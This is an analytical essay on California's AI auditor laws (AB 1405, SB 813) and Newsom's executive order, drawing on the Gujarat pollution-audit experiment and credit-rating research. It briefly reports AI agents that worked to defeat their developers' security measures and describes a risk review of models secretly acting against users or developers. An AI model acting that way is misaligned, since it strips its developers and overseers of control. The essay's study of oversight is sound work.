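The first law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so someone hired to check whether a developer has working procedures for this would be conducting a covered audit. Someone who measures how much a model helps with making a biological weapon probably wouldn't be, unless the developer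 needed the test to comply with the law.

Much of the testing that matters most for safety could therefore stay outside the register. An earlier draft of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also covered assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard", whether or not state law required them. The enacted definition omits these assessments.

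From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An auditor registers by giving the Government Operations Agency its contact details, any accreditations, the California laws it audits under and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though it can black out trade secrets.

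Auditors do not have to pass an exam to register. The agency publishes their information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, much as ClinicalTrials.gov lists trials without grading them. A registered auditor must staff each audit with people competent to do it, but the law provides for an investigation only after somebody reports a violation. The agency can then remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law sets no fines of its own.

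The register could be expensive for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that a July 2025 draft of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors had to share the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge less. The enacted version may also cost less to run than the draft.

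### A report for the company's eyes

AB 1405 is quite specific about what an auditor must write. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical audit of a developer's procedures for following its safety framework.

| Required in the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Whether the developer ran every test its framework promises before release |
| Results, with the documents behind them | Two of nine promised tests are missing from the logs |
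| Measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate | Block a release until someone signs off each test |
| Whether the company adopted and followed its own safety standards, within the audit's scope | Adopted, but not always followed |
| Limits of the audit, including gaps in access | The auditor could not interview the security team |
| A signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law | |

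The item on limits is the most useful for judging the audit itself. SecureBio voluntarily disclosed that it had less time than agreed to test Astra. In a covered audit, the auditor would have to disclose such a shortfall if it was material.

But it would disclose the gap only to the company. The auditor must give its report to the party it audited and keep the records for at least ten years. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, and the register doesn't list individual audits.

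A company can therefore shop around for a favorable report. Suppose its controls have a serious flaw that any one auditor has a 70% chance of finding. If it hires three auditors who work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The company can then show customers a clean report and withhold the other two, without any of the auditors having broken the law.

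### How independent is independent?

An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the same company. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had real responsibility for what is being audited. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

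Auditors may accept a job at an AI company the day after they finish an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months, but the enacted version dropped this requirement. An auditor who hopes to work at an AI company, where salaries are far higher than at most nonprofits, still has a reason to be agreeable.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against accountants. Those rules are older and more detailed than anything written for AI auditors. But they were written for auditing accounts, so an accounting firm that follows them fully may still need to hire someone who understands how a model can fail.

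The biggest exception concerns money. Under AB 1405, reasonable payment for an audit doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. SB 813, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop a company from hiring a different assessor the year after a bad report.

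### The voluntary tier and the courtroom

To become an IVO, an auditor must convince the agency that it can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. Its application must include the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency judges this evidence and can reject the application, which makes the designation closer to a rating of auditors than the register is. The agency can also suspend or end a designation, and its procedures must require it to consider misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other failings.

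The agency has to write the criteria with advice from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers know which tests are practical, but they also work for the companies that the IVOs will assess, so the membership of these groups deserves as much attention as the criteria.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. Its main incentive is a one-sentence provision that makes an audit under a standard identified by the agency "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

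According to Mondaq's summary, the sentence's exact meaning is unclear, but courts will probably treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. That seems likely when the audit was thorough and the company fixed what it found. An audit could also hurt the company, since a report of a flaw that the company then ignored would be strong evidence against it. The sentence refers to the fact that an audit has been performed, not to its findings, so if courts gave much weight to that fact alone, companies would have a reason to buy the cheapest audit that met the standard.

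### Earlier deadlines and bigger plans

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security measures. It brought forward the agency's deadlines, which Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports as follows.

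| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December as the date for the register. For about a year, the register should exist while unregistered auditors can still work legally. Customers could use that year to see who registers early.

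The order also called for advice on proposals that would go much further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that these included placing IVOs inside the leading companies' labs and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must already file. Four outside experts advised the agency, among them Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

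Their recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

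Together these changes would turn the register into something like a system of inspection, but they are only the experts' recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass them. One of them is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Companies couldn't avoid the surcharge if audits were compulsory, but it fits badly with the present voluntary system because it gives them another reason to skip audits.

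### Illinois requires the audit

California's laws regulate auditors but let companies decide whether to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which ensures demand for auditors.

An audit under Illinois law might not be a covered audit in California. AB 1405 refers to "state law" and has auditors list the California laws they audit under, so the term seems to mean only California law. A firm could then need to register for one client's audit but not for another's, even if the work was nearly identical.

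Critics of state-by-state AI rules reasonably complain about fragmented standards. Paying for several overlapping audits of the same model adds little safety, and auditors, who are already scarce, would spend their time filling in different forms. To limit this duplication, SB 813 requires the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere. This only helps if other states do the same and the shared standard is good, since a weak one would lower costs without improving safety.

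Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary testing that companies do for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both can be right. A legal requirement may lead a company that would have welcomed a thorough review to settle for a routine one, but it also brings at least a routine review to companies that would otherwise have had none.

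### "We want them to let us back in"

Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous, who works at METR, similarly told the California Senate that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

METR charges developers no fee but still feels the pressure, because it depends on them for access to the models it evaluates. A law that regulated only fees would not remove that pressure.

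In a letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also asked for several groups to have access at the same time, on the same terms as the company's own safety staff. This last proposal is the most promising one that needs no new law. If three groups examine the same model, a group that overlooks an obvious problem risks embarrassment when another reports it, although the developer would still choose all three.

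Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, so that developers don't control the money. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. She compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

### Auditors in Gujarat

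The best test of such a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

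They took 473 plants and picked about half at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to some plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

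The other plants kept the old system, and the engineers repeated the auditors' measurements there to test how honest it was. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. So incompetence and bad equipment alone can't explain the false reports under the old system.

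Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the rest, and the worst polluters cut the most. This is the result that matters, because pollution is what harms people. Researchers who study ratings can rarely show such an effect. The company grades in the AI Safety Index, for example, have no comparison group.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so its results don't clearly show how much each contributed. A state that copied only the central pool, because it was the easiest part to enact, couldn't count on the same effect.

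### When a third agency joined the market

California's laws might encourage more auditors to enter the field, but the history of credit ratings gives reason to worry about the added competition. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market for a long time before a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor.

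Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that competition from Fitch made the two older agencies' ratings less informative. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and where its market share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

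The likely reason is that a strict agency loses some customers now but earns trust it can charge for later. If a competitor will take much of that later business anyway, strictness is less profitable. The study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random and it may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons. But three separate measures of quality moved in the same direction.

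The lesson for AI is that the effect of competition among auditors depends on who chooses them. Ten auditors competing to please five developers could easily be worse than three. If the state assigned the auditors, they would compete on quality, or at least on whatever the state measures.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a fixed legal limit, and an engineer with the same instrument could repeat the measurement. AI auditors have few such limits. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, so a spot-check that contradicted the first report wouldn't prove that anyone had been lenient. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

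Some parts of an audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team can rerun a named test on the same model version with the same settings, or check whether the logs contain the tests that the first auditor reported. Regulators could start with these checks and review the auditor's judgments later.

Spot-checks also need a penalty behind them. Leniency doesn't pay if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L is what the auditor then loses, and G is what it gains by pleasing the client. Suppose an auditor would keep a $500,000 contract by overlooking a flaw, and would lose $2 million of future work if caught. The state then has to catch more than one lenient report in four. With a loss of $10 million, one in 20 would be enough.

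The shortage of auditors makes it hard to use removal from the register as a penalty. If only a handful of organisations can test a model for biological dangers, a regulator will hesitate to remove one, and the auditors know it. Random assignment has a similar problem, because it assumes that auditors are more or less interchangeable. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that evaluating AI takes specialists in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. A lottery among all registered auditors would sometimes assign a virology test to an auditor with no background in virology. The state could draw lots within each speciality instead, but some specialities might have only two auditors.

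Paying auditors from a central pool, instead of having the developer pay them, seems the easiest part to copy because it needs neither a settled standard nor many auditors. But it would do little to guarantee access. Gujarat's plants had to let the assigned auditor in. A central pool for AI would also need the power to require access, or the developer could still punish a critical evaluator by giving it less time and fewer documents.

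Plants in Gujarat also had a reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator received it and could act on it. Under AB 1405, the findings go only to the company. The November proposal to give regulators unredacted findings may therefore improve safety as much as any change in who pays the auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

An "independently audited" company can have had a week of interviews or a year of auditors working inside it. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the middle levels, they get more time and deeper access, and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, AAL-4, verification is continuous and strong enough to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

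They place the best current practice at about the first level and want the most advanced developers to aim for the second in the near term. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also argue that auditors should examine the organisation as well as the model, because testing one model well gives little assurance if managers can ignore the next bad result.

An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, so a company could fail an AAL-3 audit and pass an AAL-1. A buyer needs to know both the level and the result. California's rules don't use the levels, but if an auditor filled in the required section on limits honestly and the company let others read it, they would have most of what they need to work out the level.

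METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of what outsiders can do now. Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, the danger that its models might secretly act against their users or developers. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR read the report, including material withheld from the public version, and published its own verdict, which agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

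That is more useful than a pass mark, because a reader can see which parts of the argument persuaded an outsider and which didn't. Payment wasn't an obvious problem, given METR's policy. But METR was mostly assessing an argument that Anthropic had written from evidence it had collected itself, and a reviewer in that position can find a weak inference much more easily than a missing experiment.

An auditor's right to publish depends on the agreement in each case. OpenAI, for example, could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. AB 1405 gives auditors no right to publish. Anthropic volunteered for its review, and a developer with a weaker case would have had good reason not to.
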